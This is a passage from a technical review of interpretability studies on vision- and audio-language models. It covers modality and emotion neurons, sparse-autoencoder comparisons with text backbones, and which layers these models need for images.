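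A neuron with 40 visual examples, 5 text examples and 5 multimodal ones would have a visual score of 0.8. In LLaVA 1.5, only about 5.4% of neurons scored above 0.8 as visual, 14.2% as text and 5.5% as multimodal.

Xu and colleagues examined how the roughly 10,000 highest-scoring neurons of each type were distributed by layer. Visual and text neurons were common in the early and middle layers and rare in the late ones, while multimodal neurons were more common in the late layers. The same pattern appeared in InternVL 2.5, another open vision-language model. The two models have different language backbones, one with 11,008 neurons per layer and the other with 14,336, so vision-language models can evidently have similar modality profiles without sharing a backbone.

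A neuron's modality preference describes the kind of token on which it fires, not what the token is about, so it is not a concept in the sense that a culture or an emotion is. Two visual neurons in LLaVA 1.5 share a modality preference but respond to different subjects, one in layer 3 to cakes and desserts and one in layer 16 to roads and paths. A third neuron fires both on image patches that show doughnuts and on the word "doughnuts", so it counts as multimodal although its subject is close to that of the dessert neuron. One text neuron fires on the first word of each sentence.

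A profile of visual neurons therefore can't show where a model handles food or roads, and neurons for one subject may belong to several modality types. The subject labels, which GPT-4o wrote from the examples that activated each neuron most, are also rough. Activations predicted from them correlated only weakly with the real ones (0.16 for visual neurons and about 0.24 for text and multimodal neurons).

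Huang, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *MINER*, also found modality neurons mostly in the early layers, with a few at the very end. They studied Qwen2-VL and its audio counterpart, Qwen2-Audio, and scored each neuron separately on text, image, video or audio tokens. The scores combined firing rates, mean and maximum activation, and attention-weighted averages.

Zeroing 2% of the neurons lowered Qwen2-VL's average score from 0.56 to as little as 0.24 and Qwen2-Audio's from 0.69 to 0.31, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Firing rate was again a poor way to choose which neurons to zero. On one test, the model scored 0.90 with random neurons zeroed, 0.88 or 0.89 with neurons chosen by firing rate, and 0.17 with neurons chosen by one selector that combined mean and maximum activation.

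This shows that the neurons matter, but not that they are specific to a modality. Huang and colleagues chose neurons with high scores for one modality without subtracting their scores for the others, so a neuron that is strongly active on all of them can qualify. When they zeroed the chosen neurons for all modalities together, Qwen2-Audio's score on MMLU, a four-option exam, fell from 0.40 to 0.01 or less. Guessing would give 0.25, so the model had apparently stopped giving usable answers.

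### Recognizing emotion in speech

An audio-language model takes recordings as well as text, usually through an audio encoder and connector attached to a language backbone. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, looked for emotion neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3. The method is nearly the same as in the culture study, which Xiutian Zhao also led. Each model received a speech clip and selected its emotion from five options.

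The researchers compared four ways to select neurons: firing rate, entropy, mean difference and ConAct, which is the margin between the top group and the runner-up. Mean difference here is the absolute gap between a neuron's firing rate for one emotion and its average rate, so a neuron can also score highly by firing unusually rarely for that emotion. For each emotion, the researchers zeroed the top 0.5% of neurons, half the share used for culture. The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over three emotional speech datasets.

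| Model | Own emotion, ConAct | Other emotions, ConAct | Self-cross gap, ConAct | Self-cross gap, mean difference | Self-cross gap, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | −13.50 | +1.75 | −15.25 | −13.28 | +1.00 |
| Kimi-Audio | −11.65 | +0.44 | −12.09 | −12.36 | +0.10 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | −14.63 | +0.70 | −15.33 | −13.21 | −4.61 |

The largest gap for culture was −4.88, so the emotion neurons have a much more specific effect. Part of the difference may come from the task, since the correct answer in the emotion test is the emotion itself, whereas a question about a Romanian photograph rarely has "Romania" as its answer. Zeroing the anger neurons could make a model less likely to answer "anger" for any clip. It would then miss angry clips but also mislabel fewer other clips as angry, which would explain the slight gains on other emotions. Counting false positives for each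 emotion would show whether the model has lost the ability to recognize anger or just gives that answer less often.

Amplifying the neurons instead of zeroing them had the opposite effect. With ConAct, accuracy on the target emotion rose by 1.9 to 3.4 points, and accuracy on the other emotions fell slightly. A shift in response tendencies could also produce this pattern.

In all three models, the neurons selected by mean difference and ConAct cluster in layer 0, layers 6–8 and layers 19–22 of 28, with few in layers 15–18. The researchers plotted this distribution for only one of the three speech collections and used a logarithmic color scale, so the relative sizes of the clusters are uncertain.

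### Which models share a backbone

Kimi-Audio's developers started from the pre-trained Qwen2.5-7B and trained it on 585 billion audio tokens and as many text tokens (*Kimi-Audio Technical Report*, 2025). Audio Flamingo 3 has the same backbone, according to its developers' report, *Audio Flamingo 3* (2025), and *MISHAP-Bench* (2026), a test of errors in audio-language models. The developers' report lists 36 layers and 16 attention heads for the backbone, but those are the dimensions of Qwen2.5-3B. Those figures are probably a mistake, because the 28 layers in the emotion study match Qwen2.5-7B.

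Qwen2.5-Omni-7B comes from the Qwen team and also has 28 layers. It very likely started from the same weights, but the evidence is stronger for the other two models.

On emotion recognition, the related models have similar profiles. These profiles also resemble the culture profile of Qwen2.5-VL, another descendant of Qwen2.5-7B, in the early clusters and, with mean difference, in the gap at layers 15–18. A match this close between photographs and speech, and between cultures and emotions, is unlikely to be a coincidence.

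This layer profile may have little to do with emotion or culture, however. If firing rates in some backbone layers vary more with any change of input, selectors based on firing rates will pick more neurons from those layers however the inputs are grouped. The models would then have inherited a general pattern of activity rather than a layout of emotion or culture neurons. Researchers could test this by dividing the clips into five arbitrary groups and running the same selectors. If layers 0 and 6–8 stand out again, the profile is a general property of the backbone and is not specific to emotion.

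Inheritance is also not the only possible explanation, since Pangea has similar clusters on a backbone with different weights.

### Producing emotion in speech

The agreement between related models breaks down when they have to generate speech. In *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues (2026) asked models to repeat a neutral recording in a happy, angry, sad or surprised voice. They recorded gate activations and kept only the attempts that preserved the words and that an automatic judge assigned to the right emotion.

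With ConAct, the emotion neurons of Qwen2.5-Omni were concentrated in layers 11–15. In Kimi-Audio, they lay mostly in layers 19–22, with additional peaks in layer 26 for happy and angry speech. In MiniCPM-o 4.5, which has a 36-layer backbone, they were more spread out, but more of them lay in the second half. All three models had few emotion neurons in the earliest layers.

The early clusters are missing because the early layers received no emotional speech that could distinguish one group from another. Every source recording was neutral, and only the instruction and the speech the model produced differed. In the recognition task, by contrast, the input recordings contained the emotion.

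The difference between Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio may reflect how each produces sound. Qwen2.5-Omni has a separate speech module after its language model. *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026) describes Kimi-Audio's language model as splitting partway up into parallel paths for text and audio tokens. Training for different output systems could lead the late layers to serve different functions, even if both models started from the same weights. The two models also succeeded on different attempts, so the recordings behind their profiles were not identical.

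Interventions suggest that the neurons in the language backbone affect the emotion of the voice. Amplifying them in Qwen2.5-Omni raised the share of outputs with the intended emotion by about 4 points, but it also raised the rate of wrong words from 19.0% to 29.7%. In a blind comparison, 20 listeners preferred the altered version in 62% of cases and the original in 27%. The same procedure in the speech module had almost no effect.

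### Similar profiles, different neurons

In the speech-generation study, Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues selected emotion neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni twice, once from outputs that the automatic judge accepted and once from outputs that people accepted. The two selections had almost identical layer profiles but mostly different neurons. Their average Jaccard overlap, the number of shared neurons divided by the number in at least one of the sets, was only 0.118. About 21% of the neurons in one set also appeared in the other.

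This overlap is well above chance. Two random sets of about 2,652 neurons each would share only about 3%, even if both lay entirely in layers 11–15. But changing the judge replaced nearly four-fifths of the set in a single model.

Changing the language has a similar effect. In *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Koehn and colleagues (2026) selected emotion neurons separately for eight languages in Qwen2.5-Omni, Kimi-Audio, Audio Flamingo 3 and MiniCPM-o 4.5. The Jaccard overlap between the sets for different languages was mostly below 0.10. They did not publish how the neurons were distributed across layers.

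Some of the mismatch could come from small samples, since each selection used at most 50 clips per emotion. The researchers estimated that sampling noise accounts for only 13–22% of the apparent differences between languages. The true share is probably higher, because their estimate treats tokens as independent and tokens from the same clip tend to resemble each other. Selecting neurons from two separate sets of clips in the same language would give a better baseline. The clips for each language also came from a single collection of recordings, so differences in recording conditions or acting could look like differences between languages.

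Despite the small overlap, the neurons often had the same function across languages. In Kimi-Audio, zeroing neurons selected from Urdu speech gave an average self-cross gap of −15.0 on French, German, Persian and Russian, none of which were used for selection. Neurons selected from English gave −12.8, and those selected from the pooled evidence of all eight languages gave −19.3. Zeroing different selections can evidently disrupt the same ability, perhaps because many neurons contribute to it and each selection includes only some of them. Low overlap between a vision-language model and its backbone would therefore not by itself rule out that a function was inherited.

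The share of emotion-related activity common to all languages also varies among models with the same backbone. Zhao, Koehn and colleagues estimate it at 0.30 in Qwen2.5-Omni, 0.43 in Audio Flamingo 3 and 0.52 in Kimi-Audio. The backbone therefore does not fix this share, although some of the variation could arise because the models differ in how well they recognize emotions.

### What predicts the depth

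| Concept and task | Model | Selector | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image domain, reading questions | LLaVA-NeXT, InstructBLIP | Activation entropy | Peak in middle layers, second rise near the output |
| Single modality, describing images | LLaVA 1.5, InternVL 2.5 | Type of most activating examples | Early and middle |
| Both modalities, describing images | LLaVA 1.5, InternVL 2.5 | Type of most activating examples | Late |
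| Modality, mixed tasks | Qwen2-VL, Qwen2-Audio | Combined activation scores | Mostly early, a few at the end |
| Emotion, recognizing | Qwen2.5-Omni, Kimi-Audio, Audio Flamingo 3 | Mean difference, ConAct | Layers 0, 6–8 and 19–22 of 28 |
| Emotion, speaking | Qwen2.5-Omni | ConAct | Layers 11–15 of 28 |
| Emotion, speaking | Kimi-Audio | ConAct | Layers 19–22 and 26 of 28 |
| Emotion, speaking | MiniCPM-o 4.5 | ConAct | Diffuse, more in the second half of 36 |

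The first column predicts depth best, but only because it includes the task. Even with the same model and selector, emotion neurons appear in the earliest layers when the emotion is in the input but are scarce there when the model must produce it. The model column also helps somewhat, because Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio differ when they generate speech. The selector column is harder to judge because most of these studies published a profile for only one kind of selector. The comparison between recognizing emotion and speaking with it also uses different recordings. A stricter test would have one model name the emotion in a clip and then repeat the clip in the same emotion, with separate counts for input and output tokens.

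## How features of the language backbone change in multimodal training

Different sets of neurons can support the same ability, so researchers also look for inheritance in the directions of the residual stream. Two studies led by University of Oxford researchers use sparse autoencoders to compare these directions before and after multimodal training. At text positions, most directions stay close to those of the text-only backbone, although the method is biased toward that result. The features studied in most detail concern spatial relations, such as "left of" and "behind", rather than languages, cultures or emotions.

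### From neurons to features

A neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition: a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts must share them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate them again. It approximates a layer's residual-stream vector x as a sum of a few learned directions, called features:

h = ReLU(Ex + b)

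x ≈ Σᵢ hᵢvᵢ + a

Each row of the matrix E detects one feature, hᵢ is the strength of feature i, and vᵢ is its direction. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and a and b are constant offsets. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few features active at a time. The public autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B have 32,768 features per layer, eight times the number of dimensions in the residual stream, and use only the 50 strongest at each token.

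Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, trained autoencoders on five layers of LLaVA-NeXT 7B, using 1.5 billion image and text tokens. Human raters found the resulting features only slightly more interpretable than the model's neurons. In later layers, the raters more often judged a feature to have the same meaning in text and images, which agrees with Xu and colleagues' findings on neurons.

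The features an autoencoder learns also depend on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only these weights, and found that 30% of the features were shared across runs. The share also depends on how many features may be active at once. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features recurred when the limit was 64, 56% when it was 128, and almost none when it was 256.

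*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the features that recur from run to run carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable features differ individually but together span similar regions of the residual stream. Still, two autoencoders trained separately, one on a backbone and one on its vision-language descendant, could differ greatly even if the models hardly differ.

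### Comparing a feature before and after

The Oxford researchers get around this with a method called stage-wise model diffing. They take an autoencoder already trained on the text-only backbone and continue training it on the vision-language model's activations. Because training starts from the old features, feature 500 of the new autoencoder should correspond to feature 500 of the old one. If vᵢ is a feature's direction before this step and wᵢ its direction afterwards, their cosine similarity is

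sᵢ = (vᵢ · wᵢ) / (|vᵢ| |wᵢ|)

Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, and two features pointed along (1, 0) and (0, 1). After further training, the first points along (0.96, 0.28) and the second along (0.8, 0.6). The first has turned by 16 degrees, so the cosine similarity between its old and new directions is 0.96, and it counts as stable. The second has turned by 53 degrees, which gives a similarity of 0.6.

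In a real model, even a similarity of 0.6 is far higher than unrelated vectors would have. The vectors of Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 entries, and two random directions in that space typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero.

Similarity compares only directions, and E can change too, so a feature could keep its direction but become active on different inputs. High similarity is therefore evidence that the model still uses a direction, but not that the direction still has the same function.

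### Text positions and image positions

Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, a study from February 2026, applied the method to LLaVA-MORE, which combines an image encoder with Llama 3.1 8B. They used 50,000 image-question pairs from VQAv2, a collection of photographs with general questions. For each of the 32 layers, they trained four autoencoders, which differed in their starting point or in the positions that counted towards the training loss:

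| Positions | Starting point | Training tokens | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Text autoencoder | 3.2 million | 0.5% |
| Image only | Text autoencoder | 28.4 million | 3.7% |
| All | Text autoencoder | 31.6 million | 3.2% |
| All | Random weights | 31.6 million | 5.0% |

In the text-only version, features stayed closely aligned with the backbone's in every layer. In the image-only version, they rotated strongly in early layers and aligned only in later ones. The similarities appear as curves, without numbers for each layer.

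Part of the contrast could come from the amount of training, because the image-only version processed nine times as many tokens and so had more opportunity to drift. The text was also probably easier to reconstruct, because much of it is likely a fixed instruction template. It averages 64 tokens per example, while VQAv2 questions are usually only a few words long. Training both versions on the same number of tokens would make the comparison fairer. The amount of training does not explain why features rotate more in early layers than in late ones within the image-only version.

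A rotation at image positions also does not mean that the backbone has changed. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025), Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues connected an image encoder to Gemma 2 2B and trained only the connector, so the backbone kept its original weights. They applied the backbone's text autoencoders, unchanged, to the image positions. In the early layers, the autoencoders reconstructed the image vectors poorly and needed many features. Around layer 18 of 26, the error and the number of active features approached the values for text, and the strongest features began to match what the images contained. The early mismatch must come from the connector's vectors, since nothing else differs from the text model.

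Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, confirmed the late alignment for two sizes of Gemma 2 with frozen weights. But in a frozen Llama 3.1 8B, the image vectors did not align with the text features at any depth.

LLaVA-MORE also has a Llama 3.1 8B backbone, but its developers trained the backbone on images, and its image-position features do align in later layers. Multimodal training may therefore have brought image and text features together. However, the studies used different measures. Kravets and colleagues tested how well an unchanged autoencoder reconstructs image vectors, while Naghashyar and colleagues measured how far a retrained one had moved. Applying the unchanged text autoencoder to LLaVA-MORE would show whether the models really differ.

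It is also unclear how much the late alignment matters. When Rajaram and colleagues zeroed every image position in LLaVA-NeXT after layer 12, the captions stayed just as coherent. By that depth, the model has apparently moved the information it uses for captioning from the image positions to the text positions.

### What counts as a changed feature

Both Oxford studies therefore look for changed features in the text-only autoencoders. A feature counts as changed if its similarity is in the lowest quarter of all features and its average squared activation on questions about images is above a small threshold. The researchers call this average "visual energy", but in the LLaVA-MORE study they measured it at text positions, so there it shows only that a feature is active while the model reads a question about an image, not that the image activates it.

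*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, August 2026) extended the method to two more model families and named it MMDiff. The changed set contains about 5% of features in LLaVA-MORE, 20% in PaliGemma 2 and 13% in InternVL3.5-2B. These percentages do not measure how much each backbone changed, because a quarter of the features meet the similarity condition in any model, even if training barely changed them. The percentages differ because about a fifth of that quarter is active enough to be included in LLaVA-MORE, four-fifths in PaliGemma 2 and half in InternVL3.5.

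In LLaVA-MORE, most of the changed features lie in the middle layers, with fewer in deeper ones. The paper gives the count and mean similarity for each layer only in charts. By definition, the changed features are on average less similar to the backbone's than the full set is. The counts per layer follow nearly the same pattern when the thresholds vary, so the middle peak does not depend on the exact thresholds, but it may still depend on the activity condition, which would remove features with very low energy. Naghashyar and colleagues note that these features tend to lie in the early layers.

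A better estimate of the amount of change comes from matching features across the whole dictionary. For every feature in the PaliGemma 2 autoencoders, Batra and colleagues looked for the most similar feature anywhere in the backbone's autoencoder for that layer:

| Result | Features | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved | 410,709 | 96.41% |
| Rotated but still at the same index | 14,295 | 3.36% |
| Moved to another index | 0 | 0% |
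| No counterpart in the backbone | 971 | 0.23% |

By this classification, only about 15,300 features changed, but the "changed" set contains roughly 85,000. At least four-fifths of that set are therefore features that the same paper classifies as preserved.

However, the 96% figure probably overstates continuity. Training updates a feature's direction only on tokens where the feature is active, and nearly half of the features were never active on the image questions, so their directions would have stayed the same whatever happened to the model. If half of the features received no updates, about 7% of the rest would have changed. A feature for Romanian holidays, for example, would rarely be active on English questions about everyday photographs, so its high similarity would not be evidence that PaliGemma 2 still uses it.

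Starting from the text autoencoder also makes features less likely to move to other indices. The researchers' control, an autoencoder trained from random weights, doesn't test this. Without the shared starting point, an index has no common meaning in the two autoencoders, so features at the same index inevitably have almost no similarity. A more useful test would match each of the control's features to the most similar one anywhere in the text autoencoder, then compare those similarities with the ones between two autoencoders trained independently on the unchanged backbone.

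The random-start autoencoder was also trained on all positions, not just text, and on 31.6 million tokens, about a fiftieth as many as Rajaram and colleagues used. It left the most variance unexplained, and removing its ten top-ranked "spatial" features, all in layer 5, did not lower accuracy on spatial questions. This shows that the text autoencoder is a good starting point when data are limited, but it does not rule out that autoencoders trained from scratch can find such features.

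To control for random drift, Batra and colleagues also retrained eight of the PaliGemma 2 autoencoders from the same starting point with a different random seed and data order. Features at the same index in the two runs had an average similarity of 0.93, and 84% scored at least 0.9. The cut-off for the changed set in this model is 0.881, a turn of about 28 degrees. If the two runs had turned a feature that far in unrelated directions, the two versions would have a similarity of only about 0.78 (0.881 squared). Only 16% of features scored below 0.9, so many of the features near or below the cut-off must have turned in roughly the same direction in both runs.

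So the rotation is largely systematic, but the change in the model's weights is only one possible cause. The autoencoders' training data also changed from general text to short questions, and these questions now followed an image. Either difference could rotate features even if the backbone had not changed. To separate the causes, researchers could continue training the text autoencoder on the original backbone with the questions alone, and then on the model after the first training stage, before its backbone weights change. Only rotation beyond what appears in both runs would point to changed weights.

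The measured rotation also depends on which text model is used for comparison. The release page for the trained autoencoders, OX-PIXL's *MMDiff*, lists the base version of Llama 3.1 8B as the text model for LLaVA-MORE and the pre-trained version of Gemma 2 2B as the one for PaliGemma 2. If LLaVA-MORE was built on the instruction-tuned version of Llama, some of its rotation would come from tuning on text.

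### Removing spatial features

To find features used for spatial questions, both studies compared feature activity on spatial and general questions. They kept features from the changed set that were active clearly more often on the spatial questions and were still active when a neutral request, such as "Describe how the items are arranged", replaced the question. This left 711 features in LLaVA-MORE and about 1,400 in PaliGemma 2.

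They then removed one feature at a time. If v is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1, each vector y at a text position becomes

y − (y · v)v

The vector no longer has a component along v and is otherwise unchanged. The test questions come from VSR, in which the model judges whether a statement about the position of objects in a photograph is true. Each feature has its own test set, based on the relation that activates it most. The table covers the features with the largest drops in accuracy: ten each in LLaVA-MORE and PaliGemma 2, and eight in InternVL3.5.

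| Model | Backbone | Layers of these features | Mean change, spatial questions | Largest change, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | 7–18 | −10.1 points | 0.8 points |
| PaliGemma 2 | Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) | 4–15 | −12.3 points | 1.0 points |
| InternVL3.5-2B | Qwen3-1.7B (28 layers) | 13–23 | −14.6 points | 1.5 points |

These averages describe the most influential features, not typical ones, because the researchers ranked the features by the same accuracy drops they report. But selection alone could not produce effects this large. Removing the LLaVA-MORE feature for "above" lowered accuracy by 15.5 points on 341 questions, or about 53 answers. Removing ten random features from PaliGemma 2 lowered accuracy by 0.5 points on average and by 2.0 at most.

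The control for LLaVA-MORE is less clear. Both papers report identical control values for the same ten features, all but one within about 1 point of zero. The February paper describes them as the effect of removing random features from the same layer. The August paper describes them as the effect of removing the spatial feature on questions about non-spatial relations, such as "wears" or "holds", so at least one description must be wrong. The accuracy drops are also identical, although the February paper describes removing a direction at one layer and the August paper describes removing it at every layer.

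Removing a feature at every layer also means that the layer numbers in the table show where the autoencoder found the feature, not where the model depends on it. The depth at which features are found seems to depend on the task. In PaliGemma 2, the five main features for reading text in images come from layers 17–21, deeper than any of the ten spatial features.

The spatial features respond mostly to words. When Batra and colleagues kept the question but replaced the photograph with a plain grey image, the activity of the spatial features fell by only 8.3%, compared with 36.8% for the text-reading features. Removing a "left of" direction could therefore impair the model's understanding of the phrase "left of" in the statement, an ability the text-only backbone presumably already had. If removing the same direction from the backbone caused a similar loss on spatial questions in plain text,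 that would be good evidence that the function was inherited.

Batra and colleagues instead compared two stages of PaliGemma 2. Removing the ten features lowered performance by an average of 12.3 points in the later, instruction-tuned version, but by only 3.2 in the earlier one. Two of the features, for "behind" and "facing", went from slightly harmful to useful, while removing the one for "ahead of" caused the same 10.3-point loss in both versions. They conclude that the model acquired its spatial features mainly in multimodal training rather than inheriting them from the language model.

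This comparison can't support the claim about the language model, because the earlier version already has an image encoder and a connector and so isn't the text-only backbone. The size of the increase is also uncertain. The researchers chose the ten features for their large effect in the later version, so we should expect a smaller effect in any other version. And if the earlier version answers spatial questions less accurately, its accuracy can't fall as far.

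### Forcing images into the text features

Kravets and colleagues published a method called VISTA in May 2026 that trains only a linear connector and keeps both the image encoder and the language model frozen. They added a second term to the usual loss for predicting the answer: the error that the text autoencoders make when they reconstruct the image vectors in the first five layers. The connector thus learns to produce vectors that the backbone's existing text features can describe.

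With this loss, image vectors fit the text features from the first layer on in both Llama and Gemma. The researchers also had another AI model check whether the label of at least one of the three most active features at each layer matched something in the image. In Gemma 2 2B with the DINOv2 image encoder, the loss roughly tripled the match rate.

The effect on performance varied. On GQA, a test of reasoning about images, the score of the small Gemma model with DINOv2 fell from 43.5 to 42.1, while that of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 41.0 to 51.6. With another encoder, CLIP, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model's score fell from 49.6 to 44.2.

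Editing these features gives the strongest evidence that the model can use them. In 100 photographs, Kravets and colleagues subtracted the text feature for an object, such as "cat", from the image positions that covered it, or added the feature for a different object. They scored the resulting descriptions from 0 to 2. With DINOv2, the average was 1.43 for removals and 1.46 for replacements, compared with 0.22 and 0.06 for a connector trained without the extra loss. With CLIP, the loss brought no improvement. In CLIP, information about an object is at positions away from it. Only 20% of CLIP's most active positions fell on the right object, compared with 93% for DINOv2.

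VISTA can't show how multimodal training changes a backbone, because its backbone is frozen and the text features therefore stay the same. The low reconstruction error also isn't independent evidence that images and text match naturally, since the connector was trained to produce it. The runs without the extra loss are more informative about ordinary models. In those runs, the match came late in Gemma and not at all in Llama. Researchers could extend the design by unfreezing the backbone after the connector is trained, dropping the extra loss, and measuring whether the image vectors still fit the original text features.

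## Tests of which layers multimodal models need

A model may not need a layer to answer questions about images, even if that layer contains many selective neurons. Palacios and colleagues tested which layers are needed in seven vision-language models. They disabled parts of the trained models and, for two of them, repeated the second training stage on only some of the layers. Their results indicate that the backbone processes images mostly in its middle layers, which casts doubt on the role of the culture neurons in its earliest layers.

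### Skipping layers and blocking attention

The researchers used two interventions while the models ran. In attention knockout, they set the attention scores from text positions to image positions to minus infinity in a range of layers. This gives the image a weight of zero, so the text receives nothing from it in those layers, but attention within the image and within the text continues. In layer skipping, they blocked the same attention and also copied the image vectors unchanged from the start of the range to its end. If skipping does more damage than knockout, the extra damage must come from losing the processing of the image vectors.

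They averaged performance over six benchmarks and rescaled it so that 1 is the intact model and 0 is the model with no image in any layer. Every model stayed above 0.9 when they skipped the first six layers. Performance fell to about chance only when they skipped roughly the first half of the network. Skipping a window of five layers did the most damage near layer 8 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, near layer 16 in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B ("OneVision-4B" below) and near layer 12 in InternVL2-8B. Skipping a window at either end of the network did no harm.

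In OneVision-4B, knockout in layers 6–12 had no effect, but skipping the same layers greatly reduced performance. The model evidently processes the image in those layers before image information passes to the text. In LLaVA-7B, the two steps happen in the same layers.

Text prompts gave the opposite result. Skipping just a few early layers brought the models close to chance on text-only benchmarks, probably because those layers assemble word pieces into words and phrases. However, the comparison is uneven because every position in a text prompt skips the layers, including the last position, which produces the answer, while the text positions in an image prompt still pass through every layer.

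Chowdhury, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision–Language Models*, made a fairer comparison by intervening on either the image positions or the text positions of the same prompts. They replaced the outputs of the attention and feed-forward matrices with averages from 100 examples, so a layer added the same vector whatever the image showed. The models tolerated this at image positions in early and late layers, but not in the middle layers (around 14–21 of 36 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B). At text positions, it did damage in most layers. *Skip-It?* (2025) also reports that much of the processing of image tokens in early and late layers is redundant.

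Chowdhury and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model in which Zhao and colleagues found early culture neurons. For each benchmark, they replaced image processing from both ends of the network inwards until accuracy on 100 questions fell by more than 3%. On POPE, a set of questions about whether an object is in a picture, this removed 56% of the computation and lowered test accuracy from 83.3% to 81.0%. Accuracy fell more on GQA (60.7% to 51.7%) and on reading text in images (71.7% to 63.9%). A 3% drop on 100 questions is two or three answers, so the boundaries are rough. With a 1% limit, they removed nothing on POPE.

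How many layers of a model need the image also depends on the kind of answer it must give. In *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026) deleted all image positions after a chosen layer. Single-token answers held up fairly well after early deletion, but captions came close to their original quality only when the image stayed until the later layers.

### Image vectors that resemble middle-layer text

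Images can skip the first layers partly because the connector's output already resembles text from deeper in the network. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran about three million captions through several language models and stored the words' vectors at eight depths. They then searched for the stored vectors closest to each image vector. In Qwen2-7B with the SigLIP image encoder, image vectors at every depth, including the input, were closest to text vectors from layer 16. In OLMo-7B with the same encoder, most matches for image vectors at the input came from layer 8.

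The backbones in this experiment were frozen, so the resemblance arose without any change to the text model. The resemblance also helps explain why early image vectors fit the text features of their own layer so poorly. Krojer and colleagues found the same pattern in six publicly released vision-language models, but they did not test whether it affects what the models do.

### Comparing images with captions

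Palacios and colleagues measured what the vectors represent at each depth in two ways. The first measure, label overlap, uses photographs from ten classes, such as types of food. For each photograph, they took the vector at the prompt's last token, found the 30 nearest vectors from other photographs, and calculated the share that belonged to the same class. They varied which letter stood for which class, so vectors that encoded only the answer letter would not score well.

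Label overlap peaked at about 0.9 and later fell below 0.4, as the vectors regrouped by answer letter. In all three models, the peak came about four layers after the center of the most damaging window. One would expect this order if the model first moves information from the image to the text and then forms a clear representation of the class.

| Model | Layers | Most damaging window | Peak label overlap | Strong alignment of images and captions |
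|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 32 | Near layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layers 6–13 |
| InternVL2-8B | 32 | Near layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layers 8–13 |
| OneVision-4B | 36 | Near layer 16 | Layer 20 | Layers 16–22 |

The last column comes from the second measure, information imbalance. The researchers gave the model each question twice, once with an image and once with a caption in its place, and compared which prompts were neighbors in each version:

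Δ(image → text) = (2 / N²) Σᵢ rᵢ

Here N is the number of prompts. For prompt i, one finds its nearest neighbor among the image versions, and rᵢ is that neighbor's rank when captions replace the images. An invented example has four prompts:

| Prompt | Nearest neighbor with images | Rank of that neighbor with captions |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | Dog | 1 |
| Dog | Cat | 2 |
| Bus | Train | 3 |
| Train | Bus | 1 |

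The ranks add up to 7, so Δ is 2 × 7 / 16, or 0.875. Unrelated representations would give about 1. Perfect agreement would give 0.5 with only four prompts, but less than 0.001 with the 3,000 used for most datasets. Starting from the captions instead can give a different value, and comparing the two values shows whether one version predicts the other better.

Image and caption prompts were better aligned after the second training stage, when each predicted the other well in the middle layers. Captions remained more informative than images, most clearly in layers 17–27 of OneVision-4B.

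These results are for the last token. For LLaVA-7B, Palacios and colleagues also compared the image positions with the words of the captions, averaging the two directions. During training, the imbalance fell from 0.56 to 0.44 between early layers and from 0.47 to 0.33 between middle layers. Between late layers it was already 0.13 and hardly changed. Image positions therefore match the captions most closely in late layers, and training mostly improves the match in earlier ones. The second stage of training also updates the connector, so some of the improvement in early layers may come from different input vectors rather than changes in the backbone.

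### Training only some of the layers

If the middle layers do most of the image processing, training them alone should work nearly as well as full training. Palacios and colleagues repeated the second stage of training on only layers 6–16 of LLaVA-7B and layers 8–25 of OneVision-4B, then compared the results with those from training only the other layers. The table gives each score as a percentage of the score after full training.

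| | LLaVA-7B, layers 6–16 | LLaVA-7B, other layers | OneVision-4B, layers 8–25 | OneVision-4B, other layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers trained | 11 | 21 | 18 | 18 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 98.2 | 92.5 | 101.2 | 98.5 |
| Open questions | 100.2 | 95.0 | 99.1 | 95.0 |
| Matching images to captions | 101.1 | 95.1 | 100.3 | 100.5 |
| Writing captions | 98.5 | 97.1 | 98.3 | 99.0 |
| All 20 image benchmarks | 98.9 | 93.7 | 100.4 | 98.0 |
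| Six text-only benchmarks | 99.4 | 91.7 | 100.0 | 100.1 |

The gaps of 5.2 and 2.4 points are too large to come from the choice of test questions. A benchmark with 5,000 questions and 60% accuracy has a standard error of about 0.7 points, and averaging over 20 benchmarks reduces it further. Differences between training runs are a bigger concern, because the paper reports no repeats with other random seeds. The middle layers did better in both models on 14 of the 20 benchmarks, while the other layers did better in both models on none. That consistency is encouraging, but one lucky run could raise scores on many benchmarks at once.

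Relative scores also give a lot of influence to some benchmarks where the model scores low. LLaVA-7B scores 14.4% on NaturalBench, so a one-point change is 7% of its score and moves the overall average by 0.35.

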